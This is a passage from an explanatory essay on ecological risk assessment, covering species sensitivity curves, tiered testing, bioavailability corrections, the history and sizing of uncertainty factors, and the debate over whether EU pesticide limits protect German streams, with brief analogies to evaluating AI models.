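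Forbes and Calow then measured how much the choice of species matters. In published data on 11 chemicals, an average of 28% of the tested groups were algae or plants, 35% were invertebrates and 38% were fish. From general ecological patterns, they estimated that a real freshwater or marine community would be closer to 64% algae or plants, 26% invertebrates and 10% fish. They resampled the data for two of the chemicals to match these shares, which is much like reweighting a chatbot's test results to match its real users. The HC5 for cadmium fell by a factor of 3.4, and the HC5 for LAS, a detergent ingredient, rose by a factor of 3.2. These results show that the error can go in either direction and that nobody could have predicted which, but two chemicals and a rough model of a food chain can't establish the typical error.

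They also dispute the claim that the method uses all the data. Some assessors rank the species by sensitivity instead of fitting a bell curve, often reading off the HC10, the concentration that affects 10% of them. With 30 species, the HC10 is then close to the value for the third most sensitive one, and the other 27 hardly affect it. This objection doesn't apply to a fitted curve like M's, where even the hardy midge larva changed the result, though perhaps in an undesirable direction.

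Hose (2007) defended the curves on practical grounds in an exchange about limits for groundwater. Hose agreed with Forbes and Calow that an ecosystem's limits should be based on data from its own species, but there were too few such data, and regulators had to protect groundwater in the meantime. Hose also saw little evidence that the curves are consistently biased. This fits Forbes and Calow's finding that errors go both ways. It is more reassuring to a regulator setting limits for hundreds of chemicals than to anyone concerned with one river, because a limit that is three times too lax there is no safer when another limit is too strict.

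Maltby and colleagues (2005), cited in *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards*, offer a better answer to part of the criticism. They found that for pesticides that attack a specific biological process, an organism's taxonomic group predicted its sensitivity better than its habitat or region did. A mayfly from another continent may therefore be a fair substitute for a local one. This supports borrowing data from elsewhere, but it makes the mix of groups in the sample more important, and Forbes and Calow found that mix unrealistic.

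Forbes and Calow want to keep the method. They think a curve built from the ecosystem's own species would improve on uncertainty factors, and that without one, assessors should claim less. For M, this means reading "5% of species" as 5% of species like the ten in the laboratory.

### Starting cautiously and adding realism

Regulators usually start with cheap tests and cautious assumptions rather than the best available method, and ask for more data only if the chemical fails. This is called tiered assessment. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on tiered risk assessment for plant protection products for aquatic organisms* (2013) sets out such a scheme for pesticides in the waters beside fields.

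Suppose the factory expects M to reach 8 µg/L in the river. This is above every limit so far, so the factory can cut its discharge or pay for a more realistic experiment. It chooses a mesocosm experiment, which uses artificial ponds or streams that hold living communities. Researchers add M to a set of ponds at different concentrations and compare them with untreated ponds over several months. The highest concentration without a harmful effect is 50 µg/L.

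The regulator still needs to divide by a factor, because the result might differ in another pond. *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards* suggests 5 for a single good study that includes sensitive groups, since plausible no-effect levels for several chemicals spanned a factor of 1.4 to 5.4. This gives M a limit of 10 µg/L.

| Evidence on M | Starting value (µg/L) | Factor | Limit (µg/L) |
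|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term tests, three species | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Long-term tests, three species | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Curve for ten species | 31 | 5 | 6 |
| Mesocosm | 50 | 5 | 10 |

The limit has risen fifty-fold without any change in the chemical. At 8 µg/L, M fails the first three tiers and passes the last.

A mesocosm includes some of what the laboratory leaves out, such as predators, competition for food and natural light, but its results can also mislead. Test ponds seldom contain fish, so they are little use for testing a chemical to which fish are the most sensitive. Animals in a pond can't swim away from a pollutant, as some do in a river. If a chemical breaks down within hours, the researchers must keep adding more, or the experiment will show only that a brief exposure is harmless.

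The purpose of a limit matters too. Pesticide regulators may accept damage to a ditch beside a field if its community recovers. The EU sets limits for surface waters to protect lakes, rivers and coasts from lasting exposure, and it makes no allowance for recovery. The same pond experiment can therefore support approving a pesticide without showing that its concentration is acceptable in a lake. M's regulator has a similar problem, because the river flows fast and the ponds were still. ECHA advises comparing the limits from different methods before choosing one. Here the regulator keeps the limit of 6 µg/L from the curve.

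Tiered testing can safely save money only if the cheaper tiers set stricter limits. M's limits do rise from each tier to the next, but Forbes and Calow report that in earlier comparisons neither uncertainty factors nor species curves consistently gave the lower limit. A chemical could therefore pass the first tier when it would have failed the second, and the error would go undetected because testing stops after a pass.

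The opposite mistake is to treat a cautious first-tier value as a final standard. Checkai and colleagues describe how some people used US screening values for metals in soil as clean-up targets. Those values are deliberately strict so that assessors can quickly rule out harmless sites, so using them as targets can mean removing soil that does no harm.

### Correcting for the river's own water

The limit of 6 µg/L is still not adjusted for the chemistry of this river. The same amount of metal can be much more harmful in one water than in another, because organisms take up only the bioavailable part. Dissolved organic matter, such as the brown stain from peat, binds some metals, so animals take up less of them. EU law now accounts for this by setting its yearly average standards for nickel and lead as bioavailable concentrations, as *Technical guidance to implement bioavailability* (2015) explains.

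Toxicologists can correct for local water by repeating a toxicity test in it. They put water fleas in river water and in standard laboratory water and add M to both. If half the animals die at 500 µg/L in river water and at 200 µg/L in laboratory water, the water-effect ratio is 500 / 200 = 2.5. The regulator multiplies the general limit by this ratio, so the river's limit becomes 15 µg/L and the factory may discharge M. In a clear, soft mountain stream, the ratio might be 0.5 and the limit 3 µg/L. The correction makes sense only if the general limit came from tests in similar laboratory water. Applying it to the limit from the ponds would be a mistake because pond water has its own chemistry.

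The other way is to calculate the effect. A biotic ligand model treats the surface of a fish's gill, or a similar tissue, as a set of binding sites for which the metal competes with calcium and other ions. Assessors enter the river's acidity, calcium, organic matter and other chemistry, and the model predicts how much metal the water must contain for a harmful amount to bind to the gill. This resembles Steel's comparative process tracing because scientists compare two rivers at the stage where they know the rivers differ. The calculation is also inexpensive enough to repeat every season, which helps because a flood can change a river's chemistry overnight. Scientists have to calibrate the model for each metal, and for an untested species they assume that its binding sites work like those of a tested one.

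These corrections can matter more than the choice of how many species to protect. In the example of molybdate in soil, Checkai and colleagues found that allowing for bioavailability changed the limit a great deal, more than changing the level of protection did. The EU and Australia correct their soil limits in this way. Canada and the United States favour tests in which organisms take up the metal easily, which gives limits that are safe but often too strict.

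Neither the ratio nor the model covers the river's other differences, such as its temperature, its floods, the other pollutants in it and the species that live there. Ecologists mostly rely on judgement for these. EPA considers a result more likely to hold in another region when the species and the exposure are the same. For example, it expects granular carbofuran, a pesticide, to affect seed-eating birds similarly across the United States if farmers apply it at similar rates. But it warns that carrying over a result may be inappropriate when regions differ greatly in the forces that shape an ecosystem, such as fire, light, temperature swings or the flow of water. It gives no numerical threshold for these differences.

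### Borrowing data from a similar chemical

Suppose the factory also wants to discharge a new solvent that nobody has tested on fish. Ecologists can estimate its toxicity from similar chemicals, a method called read-across. Many simple organic chemicals harm fish by building up in their cell membranes, and those that dissolve more readily in fat are more toxic. Suppose one solvent from the same family kills half the fish at 100 milligrams per litre, and another that is ten times as soluble in fat relative to water does so at 10. If the new solvent's solubility in fat relative to water is midway between theirs on a logarithmic scale, it should kill half the fish at about 32 milligrams per litre.

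This type of estimate gives a chemical's minimum toxicity. ECHA calls it baseline toxicity and warns that a substance may be far more harmful if it also reacts with tissue or blocks a process such as photosynthesis. A small change to a molecule can add such an effect, so chemists look for fragments known to cause one. EPA considers it inappropriate to predict toxicity from structure unless the chemicals act in a similar way, and it is often hard to tell whether they do. A developer who relies on an old AI model's safety results for its successor has the same difficulty, because the two models may be alike in most respects and still fail in different ways.

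EU rules differ on how far to trust these predictions. Under set conditions, ECHA lets companies replace some tests with valid predictions from chemical structure. *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards* is stricter. It allows predictions to fill minor gaps or help choose an uncertainty factor, but not to supply the toxicity value a limit is based on. The estimate of 32 for the solvent could therefore help the regulator decide how cautious to be, but the factory would still have to pay for the fish test.

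## How large should an uncertainty factor be?

The limit for metal M depended as much on the factors of 1,000, 10 and 5 as on the toxicity tests. Most such factors began as judgements, and scientists looked for supporting data later. A factor for applying results from temperate waters to tropical ones is an exception, because researchers calculated it from toxicity data on 18 chemicals.

### Where the round numbers came from

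Chapman, Fairbrother and Brown point out in *A critical evaluation of safety (uncertainty) factors for ecological risk assessment* (1998) that some of the factors in use have changed little since 1945. In 1945, an American oil company's laboratory published an early manual for testing industrial waste on fish. According to Hunn's *History of Acute Toxicity Tests with Fish, 1863-1987* (1989), the manual had little influence because only 300 copies existed.

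Regulators multiplied the lethal concentration from short tests by a small fraction, called an application factor, to estimate a concentration that fish could live in permanently. According to SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, the popular values around 1971 were 5–10% for pollutants that break down and 1–10% for those that persist, which amounts to dividing by 10 to 100. Many pollution biologists objected that no data supported these fractions and wanted longer tests that would detect harm short of death.

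The best-known factor comes from food safety. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed dividing the highest dose that did not harm animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. Fitzhugh and two retired colleagues recalled the choice in FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980). Fitzhugh said they had looked at substances that people already consumed safely. Bert Vos remembered that 100 seemed so large that nobody could be wrong by more. Geoffrey Woodard thought they might have picked the number first and justified it afterwards. A colleague had compared toxic doses in animals and people for about 300 chemicals and found an average difference of about tenfold, which they multiplied by a "nice round number of 10". The three men were recalling events from 26 years earlier, but they had little reason to make their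 work sound less rigorous than it was.

If the average difference was tenfold, a factor of 10 would be too small for roughly half of all chemicals, and the other factor of 10 would have to cover the shortfall as well as the uncertainty it was meant for. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces how the meaning of the combined factor of 100 changed. In 1957, an international expert committee endorsed 100 as an allowance for differences between species, illness, errors in estimating what people eat, and chemicals that are more harmful together. By the early 1980s, toxicologists read it as 10 for differences between animals and people and 10 for differences among people. That left no allowance for mixtures of chemicals, but the total was still 100. When the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided the two tens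 into smaller factors in 1993, his limited data could have justified a 10 just for differences in how species absorb and break down chemicals. He chose factors that multiplied to 100, which spared regulators from reassessing every chemical.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) kept the 100 when it revised its defaults in October 2026. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, explain that regulators around the world use this number, so changing it would take international agreement. They ask EFSA to convene a group to review it. Their guidance is about food and human health rather than ecosystems, but it shows how regulators can replace a round number with something better:

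- **Short studies.** To get from a 90-day animal study to lifelong exposure, assessors divide by 2. In several comparisons, the safe dose in shorter studies was on average 1 to 2.6 times that in longer ones. Individual chemicals varied more, and in one set of rat studies a quarter of the ratios were above 5.1. Part of the gap arose because growing rats eat less for their weight, so their dose falls over time.
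- **No harmless dose found.** If even the lowest dose did harm, assessors divide it by the spacing between the study's doses. With doses of 10, 40 and 160, they divide by 4. The traditional factor was 3, but the true ratio depends largely on how far apart the researchers set the doses.
- **A known difference.** Cats are poor at one of the chemical reactions that clear some substances from the body. For those substances, assessors may add a factor of 5.
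- **Missing types of study.** There is no default, and experts have to justify a number case by case.

### A factor calculated from data

Many tropical countries base their water quality limits on tests of species from Europe and North America. Kwok, Leung and colleagues (2007), in *Comparison of Tropical and Temperate Freshwater Animal Species' Acute Sensitivities to Chemicals*, asked how much extra caution this requires. For ammonia, nine metals, six pesticides and two other organic chemicals, they collected the concentrations that killed half the animals of each species in short tests. They sorted the species by whether they lived in the tropics and fitted a species sensitivity distribution to each group. From each curve they read the HC10, here the concentration that is lethal to half the animals in 10% of species. They preferred it to the HC5 because a small data set gives a more certain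 estimate of it. They then calculated

HC10 ratio = temperate HC10 / tropical HC10

If a chemical's HC10 is 100 µg/L for temperate species and 20 µg/L for tropical ones, the ratio is 5, and a tropical country should divide the temperate limit by 5. If the tropical HC10 is 200 µg/L, the ratio is 0.5 and the temperate limit is already strict enough.

The ratios ranged from 0.013 to 16.2. Tropical species were more sensitive to 6 of the 18 chemicals: ammonia, arsenic, zinc, phenol and the pesticides chlordane and chlorpyrifos. Temperate species were more sensitive to 11, including seven of the nine metals. For the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, which group was more sensitive depended on the statistical method.

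Kwok and colleagues then treated the chemicals as a sample of all chemicals, much as ecologists treat the tested species as a sample of all species. They fitted a log-normal curve to the ratios and found the value that 95% of ratios should fall below. They did this with four ways of estimating the HC10s:

| How they estimated each HC10 | Chemicals | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting standard curve | 10 | 13.8 |
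| Resampling the data, with no assumed curve | 14 | 9.6 |
| The same, plus a hybrid method for chemicals with few tropical data | 18 | 10.9 |
| Line through the four results nearest the 10% point | Not all necessarily usable | 13.4 |

The average is 11.9, which Kwok and colleagues rounded to 10 for ease of use. They calculated that the limit would be no higher than the tropical HC10 for 90% of chemicals if adjusted by a factor of 6, and for 61 to 63% if not adjusted.

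The formula is like the one for the HC5:

log F = m + z × s

Here F is the factor, m and s now describe the logarithms of the ratios, and z depends on the share of chemicals to cover (1.645 for 95%). A curve with m = −0.245 and s = 0.803, using logarithms to base 10, reproduces the published averages. For 95% of chemicals, log F = −0.245 + 1.645 × 0.803 = 1.076, so F is 11.9. The same curve gives the factor for any other share:

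| Share of chemicals covered | Factor |
|---|---|
| 62% | 1 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 12 |
| 99% | 42 |

Going from 90% to 95% doubles the factor, and going from 95% to 99% more than triples it. As with the share of species to protect, the data can't determine which row to use. The last row is also little more than a guess, since 18 chemicals are far too few to estimate the most extreme 1%. Even the factor for 95% would have a 90% confidence interval of about 5 to 50 if the 18 were a random sample.

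A single factor also fits individual chemicals badly. For a chemical with a ratio of 16.2, dividing the temperate limit by 10 still leaves it 1.6 times too high for tropical species. For a chemical with a ratio of 0.013, the temperate limit is already 77 times stricter than tropical species need, and dividing by 10 makes it 770 times stricter.

### Is the difference really about the tropics?

Some of the measured difference may come from the test conditions. The tropical tests typically used water about 5°C warmer, and warmth can raise or lower a chemical's toxicity. Kwok and colleagues reply that tropical rivers are warm too, so a regulator needs the combined effect of species and temperature anyway. That is a good answer for setting an uncertainty factor, although it would not help someone trying to explain the difference.

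The mix of species tested is a bigger problem. For most of the pesticides, the tropical data were mainly on fish, while the temperate data also included many crustaceans and insects. Tropical species could look hardy only because researchers had not tested the sensitive ones. Kwok and colleagues cite an earlier fish-only comparison by Dyer and colleagues, which found no apparent difference between tropical and temperate species for six of the same chemicals. The tropical tests were also of lower quality, because most reported the concentration researchers meant to add to the water rather than the measured one.

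Later studies recommended smaller factors. *Comparison of temperate and tropical freshwater species' acute sensitivities to chemicals* (2019) repeated the freshwater analysis with more data and arrived at a factor of 5. It also reversed the earlier result for arsenic and chlorpyrifos, which now appeared more harmful to temperate species. For salt water, *The difference between temperate and tropical saltwater species' acute sensitivity to chemicals* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2014) found ratios between 0.094 and 2.19 for 11 chemicals and recommended a factor of 2. *Effects of unionised ammonia on tropical freshwater organisms* (Wang and Leung, 2015) reported new tests on ten tropical species and recommended a factor of 4 for ammonia in fresh water.

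Ammonia shows the risk of borrowing a factor from another case. Tropical species are more sensitive to it in fresh water, but in salt water temperate species are about ten times as sensitive as tropical ones. An assessor who applied the saltwater ratio to a tropical river would raise the temperate limit about tenfold instead of dividing it by 4, making it about 40 times too high. By contrast, the new freshwater tests were consistent with the ratio for ammonia that Kwok and colleagues had estimated, between 2.4 and 4.3.

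The factor fell from 10 to 5 because of better data, so part of the original factor was probably an allowance for limited evidence. Neither number is evidence about extrapolating from laboratory to river, or about AI. For AI systems, researchers would have to collect their own ratios between settings.

### What happens when assessors multiply factors

Chapman and colleagues object that dividing by a factor only estimates the harmless level in the field, and that regulators can easily mistake the estimate for the level itself. They recommend reporting a range. For example, with a temperate limit of 60 µg/L, the four factors that Kwok and colleagues calculated would give tropical limits from 4.3 to 6.3 µg/L. Chapman and colleagues also want experiments to replace default factors where possible, so that the result predicts where harm begins instead of staying well below it. They argue that the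 precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before they have proof of harm, in effect calls for an infinitely large factor. That is unfair to its milder versions, but regulators can't use caution alone to decide when a factor is large enough.

In practice, assessors have not agreed on how large an uncertainty factor should be. Duke and Taggart (2000), in *Uncertainty factors in screening ecological risk assessments*, examined 29 assessments of risks to wildlife at contaminated sites in California. Twenty-four used a hazard quotient, which is an animal's estimated exposure divided by a safe dose, and 23 of those applied uncertainty factors. The largest combined factor in each assessment ranged from 10 to 3,000. Suppose a dose of 30 milligrams harms laboratory animals and wild animals take in 1 milligram. Dividing the harmful dose by 10 gives a safe dose of 3 milligrams, so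 the site passes, but dividing it by 3,000 gives a safe dose of 0.01 milligrams, so the wild animals' exposure is 100 times the safe dose.

Some of this variation is legitimate because some sites had better data than others. But Duke and Taggart also found that assessors chose and applied the same types of factor inconsistently, and that the results were not always cautious by the standards of official guidelines and the scientific literature.

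Multiplying factors makes it hard to know how cautious the result is. Suppose an assessor has to bridge three gaps, from short to long exposure, from tested to untested species and from laboratory to river, and uses a factor of 10 for each. The total is 1,000. How much that covers depends on facts that the multiplication leaves out. In the table, each gap follows a log-normal curve with the same spread:

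| True size of the three gaps | Factor that covers 95% of cases | Share of cases that 1,000 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typically 1, above 10 in 5% of cases, independent | 54 | 99.8% |
| The same, but always large together | 1,000 | 95% |
| Typically 10, independent | 54,000 | 50% |

In the top row, 1,000 is almost 20 times larger than necessary, which is the excess caution that EPA warns about. In the bottom row, 1,000 is too small half the time, because multiplying three typical values gives another typical value. Martin and colleagues make a similar point about the factor of 100 used for human health. Its designers meant each part to be adequate for ordinary cases, although people often call it a worst case multiplied by a worst case.

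### Probabilities instead of round numbers

The alternative is to describe each gap with a probability distribution and calculate the combined factor. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each gap, multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times and reports the value that 95% of the products fall below. For independent log-normal gaps, a formula gives the same answer:

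log F = Σ m + 1.645 × √(Σ s²)

In the top row of the table, each m is 0 and each s is 0.608, so log F is 1.73 and F is 54. Craig (2006) shows in *Uncertainty factors in ecotoxicological risk management* that fairly simple statistical models can produce one factor for several sources of uncertainty, which would let regulators keep the convenience of dividing by a single number.

In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), EFSA accepts cautious defaults but now wants assessors to quantify how much uncertainty they cover. Assessors can calculate bounds even when they don't know the shapes of the distributions. If each of three gaps exceeds 10 in at most 5% of cases, then at least one of them exceeds 10 in at most 15% of cases. Their product can exceed 1,000 only in those cases, so a factor of 1,000 covers at least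 85% of cases, even if the gaps are related.

But a probabilistic factor is only as reliable as the distributions used to calculate it. Martin and colleagues warn that the choice of distribution affects the result, and data are usually scarcest for the extreme cases that determine it. A calculated factor of 54 can look more scientific than a round 100 but still depend on a guess about how often two gaps are large together.

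### Why keep a default at all?

*G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* notes that default uncertainty factors are convenient but can overstate or understate the risk when applied rigidly. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* denies that the factors are arbitrary, and quotes a maxim about not seeking exactness where only an approximation is possible. The maxim justifies using an approximate factor, but it doesn't justify any particular value.

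A better argument is that regulators can't avoid choosing a factor. A tropical country that adopts M's limit of 6 µg/L unchanged, because it has no data on local species, has in effect chosen a factor of 1. That was too small for about a third of the chemicals that Kwok and colleagues studied. An explicit factor of 5 would lower the limit to 1.2 µg/L and give critics a number to dispute. They could point out that most metals were less harmful to tropical species than to temperate ones, or that M's limit already includes a factor of 5 for what the species curve left out, so dividing again may count the same gap twice.

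An explicit default also gives companies a reason to pay for tests, if good results can reduce it. Bennekou and colleagues let assessors depart from any of EFSA's defaults if they explain why, and tell them to use reliable substance-specific data instead whenever they have it. For M, testing a few local fish, crustaceans and insects would be more informative than debating at length whether the default should be 5 or 10.

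## Have ecological safety factors protected real ecosystems?

Europe has detailed evidence on pesticides because regulators set a numerical limit for each one and researchers have measured pesticide levels and aquatic life. In tests of single pesticides in artificial ponds and streams, limits based on the standard safety factors were mostly low enough to protect aquatic life. Real farmland streams are in much worse condition, with many pesticides present together, some above their limits, and few vulnerable insects. Industry and university scientists disagree about how much of this damage pesticides have caused.

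### How the EU approves a pesticide

A pesticide passes the regulators' assessment only if its predicted environmental concentration is below its regulatory acceptable concentration. The predicted concentration comes from a computer model of how much pesticide will drift, run off or drain from a sprayed field into the water beside it. The acceptable concentration is usually a toxicity result divided by an uncertainty factor.

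Suppose an insecticide immobilises half the water fleas in a short test at 50 µg/L. Dividing by the usual first-tier factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.5 µg/L. If the modelled concentration in a stream is 0.8 µg/L, the manufacturer can pay for a mesocosm experiment, which may justify a higher limit. It can also propose an unsprayed strip beside the stream, which might lower the modelled concentration to 0.4 µg/L.

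The model describes a realistic worst case. Real concentrations should exceed its prediction in no more than 10% of situations across space and time, and they should exceed the limit no more often, since the limit is higher than the prediction. The system can fail if more pesticide reaches the water than the model predicts, or if the limit is too high.

### Limits checked against artificial ponds

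Mesocosms can show whether a limit from laboratory tests is too high. In *Acute toxicity tests with Daphnia magna, Americamysis bahia, Chironomus riparius and Gammarus pulex*, Brock and Van Wijngaarden (2012) collected mesocosm results for 31 insecticides and estimated the concentration at which each began to affect the community. They counted a first-tier limit as protective if it was below that threshold, and treated single and repeated spraying as separate cases.

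Limits set using only a water flea test, with the result divided by 100, were generally protective for organophosphates and carbamates, two older families of nerve poisons. For pyrethroids, another family, they were protective in 7 of 11 cases. The limits for neonicotinoids, a newer family that is much more toxic to insects than to water fleas, were all between 28 and 17,020 times too high. Covering the worst case would have required a factor of 1.7 million instead of 100.

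Adding a test on midge larvae worked far better. When Brock and Van Wijngaarden took the lower of the water flea and midge results and still divided by 100, the limit was protective in 25 of 26 cases. The exception was fenoxycarb, which disrupts insects' growth. They suspect its mesocosm threshold was too strict, because it depended on brief dips in the numbers of one small crustacean. EU guidance already called for a longer midge test for such insecticides, but limits based on that test and the water flea test were still too high in 4 of 23 cases, by a factor of up to 25.

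Van Wijngaarden, Maltby and Brock (2015), in *Acute tier‐1 and tier‐2 effect assessment approaches*, ran a similar check on EFSA's newer rules. Arts, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Protectivity Check of the Tier-1 Pesticide Risk Assessment for Aquatic Primary Producers*, compared two ways of reading the plant tests for weedkillers and a few fungicides that act like them. The newer uses only the concentration that halves a plant's growth rate, while the older could also use the concentration that halves its final mass.

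| Check | Basis of the limit | Protective cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brock and Van Wijngaarden, insecticides | Short tests on water flea and midge, divided by 100 | 25 of 26 |
| van Wijngaarden and colleagues, insecticides | EFSA's first tier, short tests | 27 of 29 |
| The same | HC5 from a species curve, divided by 3 | 23 of 27 |
| The same | HC5 from a species curve, divided by 6 | 25 of 27 |
| Arts and colleagues, weedkillers | Older reading of plant tests | 13 of 16 |
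| The same | Growth rate only | 11 of 16 |

Limits based on long-term tests had smaller safety margins. Brock, Bhatta and colleagues (2016) examined 36 cases in *Is the chronic Tier‐1 effect assessment approach for insecticides protective for aquatic ecosystems?* The limits were protective except for one neonicotinoid and, when the tests left out a sensitive shrimp, several pyrethroids. But for many of the insecticides, the margin was less than tenfold. A conference poster by Brock, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, *Are the Tier-1 effect assessment approaches in the EFSA Aquatic Guidance Document protective?*, reports that 93% of limits based on short-term tests were protective, compared with 83% of those based on long-term tests.

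So a company that passes the first tier and stops testing usually has a limit that a mesocosm test would have confirmed. But the factor of 100 still suits individual chemical families poorly. When the tests included water fleas, midges and the shrimp, the limits for organophosphates were on average 158 times lower than they needed to be, judging by the mesocosm results. The same factor was thousands of times too small for a neonicotinoid tested only on water fleas.

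These checks compare one kind of experiment with another. The mesocosms received a single insecticide at a concentration the researchers chose, while a real stream may receive dozens.

### What researchers found in German streams

Matthias Liess and colleagues studied 101 sites on small lowland streams across Germany for *Pesticides are the dominant stressors for vulnerable insects in lowland streams* (2021). The German Environment Agency commissioned the work, and its summary is titled *Wherever spraying takes place, streams are damaged*. From April to July in 2018 and 2019, the team took water samples every three weeks in ordinary weather. Automatic samplers took more when heavy rain raised the water level. Liess and Schreiner report in *Pesticides threaten vulnerable invertebrates in streams* that pesticide exposure in these rain samples was up to ten times as high as in ordinary samples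 from the same place.

The team also collected insects and other small animals in June and worked out what share belonged to species at risk from pesticides because they are sensitive, breed slowly and are slow to return after a loss. In 83% of the agricultural streams, the share was too low to meet the ecological target. In 81%, at least one pesticide exceeded its limit. The team used the relationship between toxicity and the loss of vulnerable animals to estimate that limits would have to be 5 to 40 times lower, depending on the pesticide, to protect these communities.

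### Seventeen pesticides at their permitted levels

A survey of streams can't show whether pesticides caused harm because the limit was too high or because the limit was exceeded. Mohr, Meinecke and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Effects of a realistic pesticide spraying sequence for apple crop* by controlling the doses. They built eight indoor streams in Berlin, each 74 metres long, and stocked them with plants, algae, snails and insect larvae. Following a spraying record from apple orchards near Lake Constance, they dosed four of the streams on 19 days between April and July. The doses included 17 pesticides, each at its regulatory acceptable concentration. The other four, chosen at random, received tap water.

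The treated communities diverged from the untreated ones, especially in the second half of the experiment. Mohr and colleagues analysed 25 measures of particular algae, invertebrates and emerging insects. None differed significantly in average level between treated and untreated streams, but 8 differed significantly in how much they varied from stream to stream. Chance alone would produce one or two such results. The researchers interpret the greater variation in treated streams as a general sign of disturbance.

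That is weaker evidence of harm than a fall in numbers would be, but with only four streams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall. Some doses were also too low. Dithianon, a fungicide that breaks down quickly in water, was almost undetectable four hours after dosing. The team could not trace the effects to particular pesticides.

The researchers chose at random which streams received pesticides, so phosphorus or poor habitat is unlikely to explain the difference. Bad exposure forecasts can't explain it either, because the researchers aimed for the permitted concentrations. The result suggests that limits set one pesticide at a time can be too high for a whole season's spraying. It doesn't show how common this is, because a real stream would rarely have all 17 pesticides at their limits.

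### How often do pesticides exceed their limits?

Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025) argue in *The European regulatory system for plant protection products* that pesticides rarely exceed their limits and that the system protects wildlife well. They work for BASF, Syngenta, Bayer and a German pesticide industry association. For the 20 pesticides that most often exceeded their limits in Liess's data, they counted the samples over the limit instead of the streams. Fifteen exceeded their limits in less than 6% of samples. The other five ranged from 8.4% for imidacloprid to 34.4% for thiacloprid, both neonicotinoids.

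These figures are compatible with exceedances in 81% of streams. The team took about eight samples per stream. If 20 pesticides each independently exceeded their limits in 1% of samples, a stream with eight samples would have an 80% chance of at least one exceedance. The share of streams with an exceedance is a better measure of the danger to insects, because a short pulse of one pesticide can harm them, while the share of samples is better for judging the forecast for a particular pesticide.

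Schriever and colleagues also object that Liess's team used stricter limits for six pesticides than regulators had set at authorisation. Only three pesticides exceeded the original limits in more than 6% of samples. Schäfer, Backhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient environmental protection by the European regulatory framework for pesticides*, reply that the original limits depend largely on manufacturers' data and that regulators revise them as evidence arrives. The stricter values came from the German authorities. The industry count may show that farmers met the rules in force, but meeting them may not have protected insects if the original limits were too high.

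Schriever and colleagues had concentration forecasts for 16 of the 20 pesticides. The highest measured concentration exceeded the forecast for 13 of them, but this happened in less than 6% of samples, which is within the 10% goal. Schäfer and colleagues, who include Liess, cite a synthesis of many large studies in which concentrations exceeded forecasts, limits or other thresholds in 5% to 45% of cases. In most of the studies, more than 75% of sites had concentrations above a threshold. The synthesis is stronger evidence than a single data set, but the bottom of its range meets the goal, and the range combines thresholds that mean different things.

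Part of the disagreement is about when to sample. Schriever and colleagues cite a Belgian study that sampled daily for several years and found concentrations above limits on less than 3% of days. Schäfer and colleagues object that the study covered only three places and that most of the days fell outside the spraying season. If a stream is above a limit on ten days, all within a 100-day season, that is 10% of the season but 2.7% of the year. Liess's rain-triggered samplers have the opposite bias, because they collect water when concentrations are likely to be high. Regulators would therefore need to specify which days count toward a goal of 10%.

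Official statistics can mislead in a similar way. Schriever and colleagues note that if the EU standard for good chemical status excluded a group of persistent pollutants, only 3% of surface waters would fail it. But according to Schäfer and colleagues, the standard's list of substances included only four of the pesticides authorised between 2010 and 2015, less than 1% of them.

The strongest industry argument is that some of the pesticides come from sources the model leaves out. It covers fields that farmers spray correctly, but not spills, farmyard drains or sewage works. A separate investigation found that wastewater had affected, or probably affected, 32 of 44 sites from the same monitoring campaign. Schäfer and colleagues answer that pesticides harm mayflies whatever their source, and that few pesticides have substantial uses outside farming. They concede that these sources are beyond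 the scope of pesticide authorisation, and they blame poor coordination between EU laws more than the assessment itself.

### Did pesticides cause the losses?

Streams with more pesticide also tend to have more phosphorus, more metals and more channel damage. In *Is Agricultural Pesticide Pressure of Prime Relevance for the Composition of Macroinvertebrate Communities in Small Agricultural Streams?*, Hommen, Claßen and colleagues object that Liess's team relied on an index designed to respond to pesticides. They analysed the whole community instead and found that pesticides explained 1.3% of the variation between agricultural streams, which was not statistically significant. The industry association paid for their analysis, and Schriever was a co-author.

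That is a good reason to doubt that pesticides are the main influence on the whole community, but it is less relevant to the vulnerable species, which a limit also has to protect. In this analysis, the eight best factors together explained only 12% of the variation.

Moore and Rathjens (2025) pointed out that Liess's team collected animals in June but used water samples from as late as July, and a pesticide that arrives in July can't have killed an insect already missing in June. Nguyen, Schreiner and Schäfer, in *Robustness of pesticide and other environmental stressors as key drivers*, reanalysed the data to see how much this and other choices mattered. Pesticide toxicity alone explained 36% of the variation in the index of vulnerable species when they used all the samples, and 27% when they used only the earlier ones.

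They then compared pesticides with other stressors in four versions of the analysis. For vulnerable species, pesticides were the strongest factor in three versions, and phosphorus was the strongest in the fourth, which used only the earlier water samples. No stressor accounted for more than half of the explained variation in any version. The reanalysis also found undocumented choices in the original paper, such as using only 13 of the 18 variables it described.

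Schreiner and Schäfer had worked on the original study, so their check was not independent, but it weakened their own headline finding. Pesticides are probably one of the main causes of the losses, but the data don't support calling them the dominant cause. The estimate that limits should be 5 to 40 times lower is also uncertain, because phosphorus or poor habitat may have caused some of the damage it attributes to pesticides.

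Evidence from other places and organisms also points to harm. Schäfer and colleagues report a review of meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) covering 51 combinations of pesticides and organisms. Effects were negative in 39 combinations, significantly so in 17, and positive in five, none of them significantly.

### Which failures would a larger factor have prevented?

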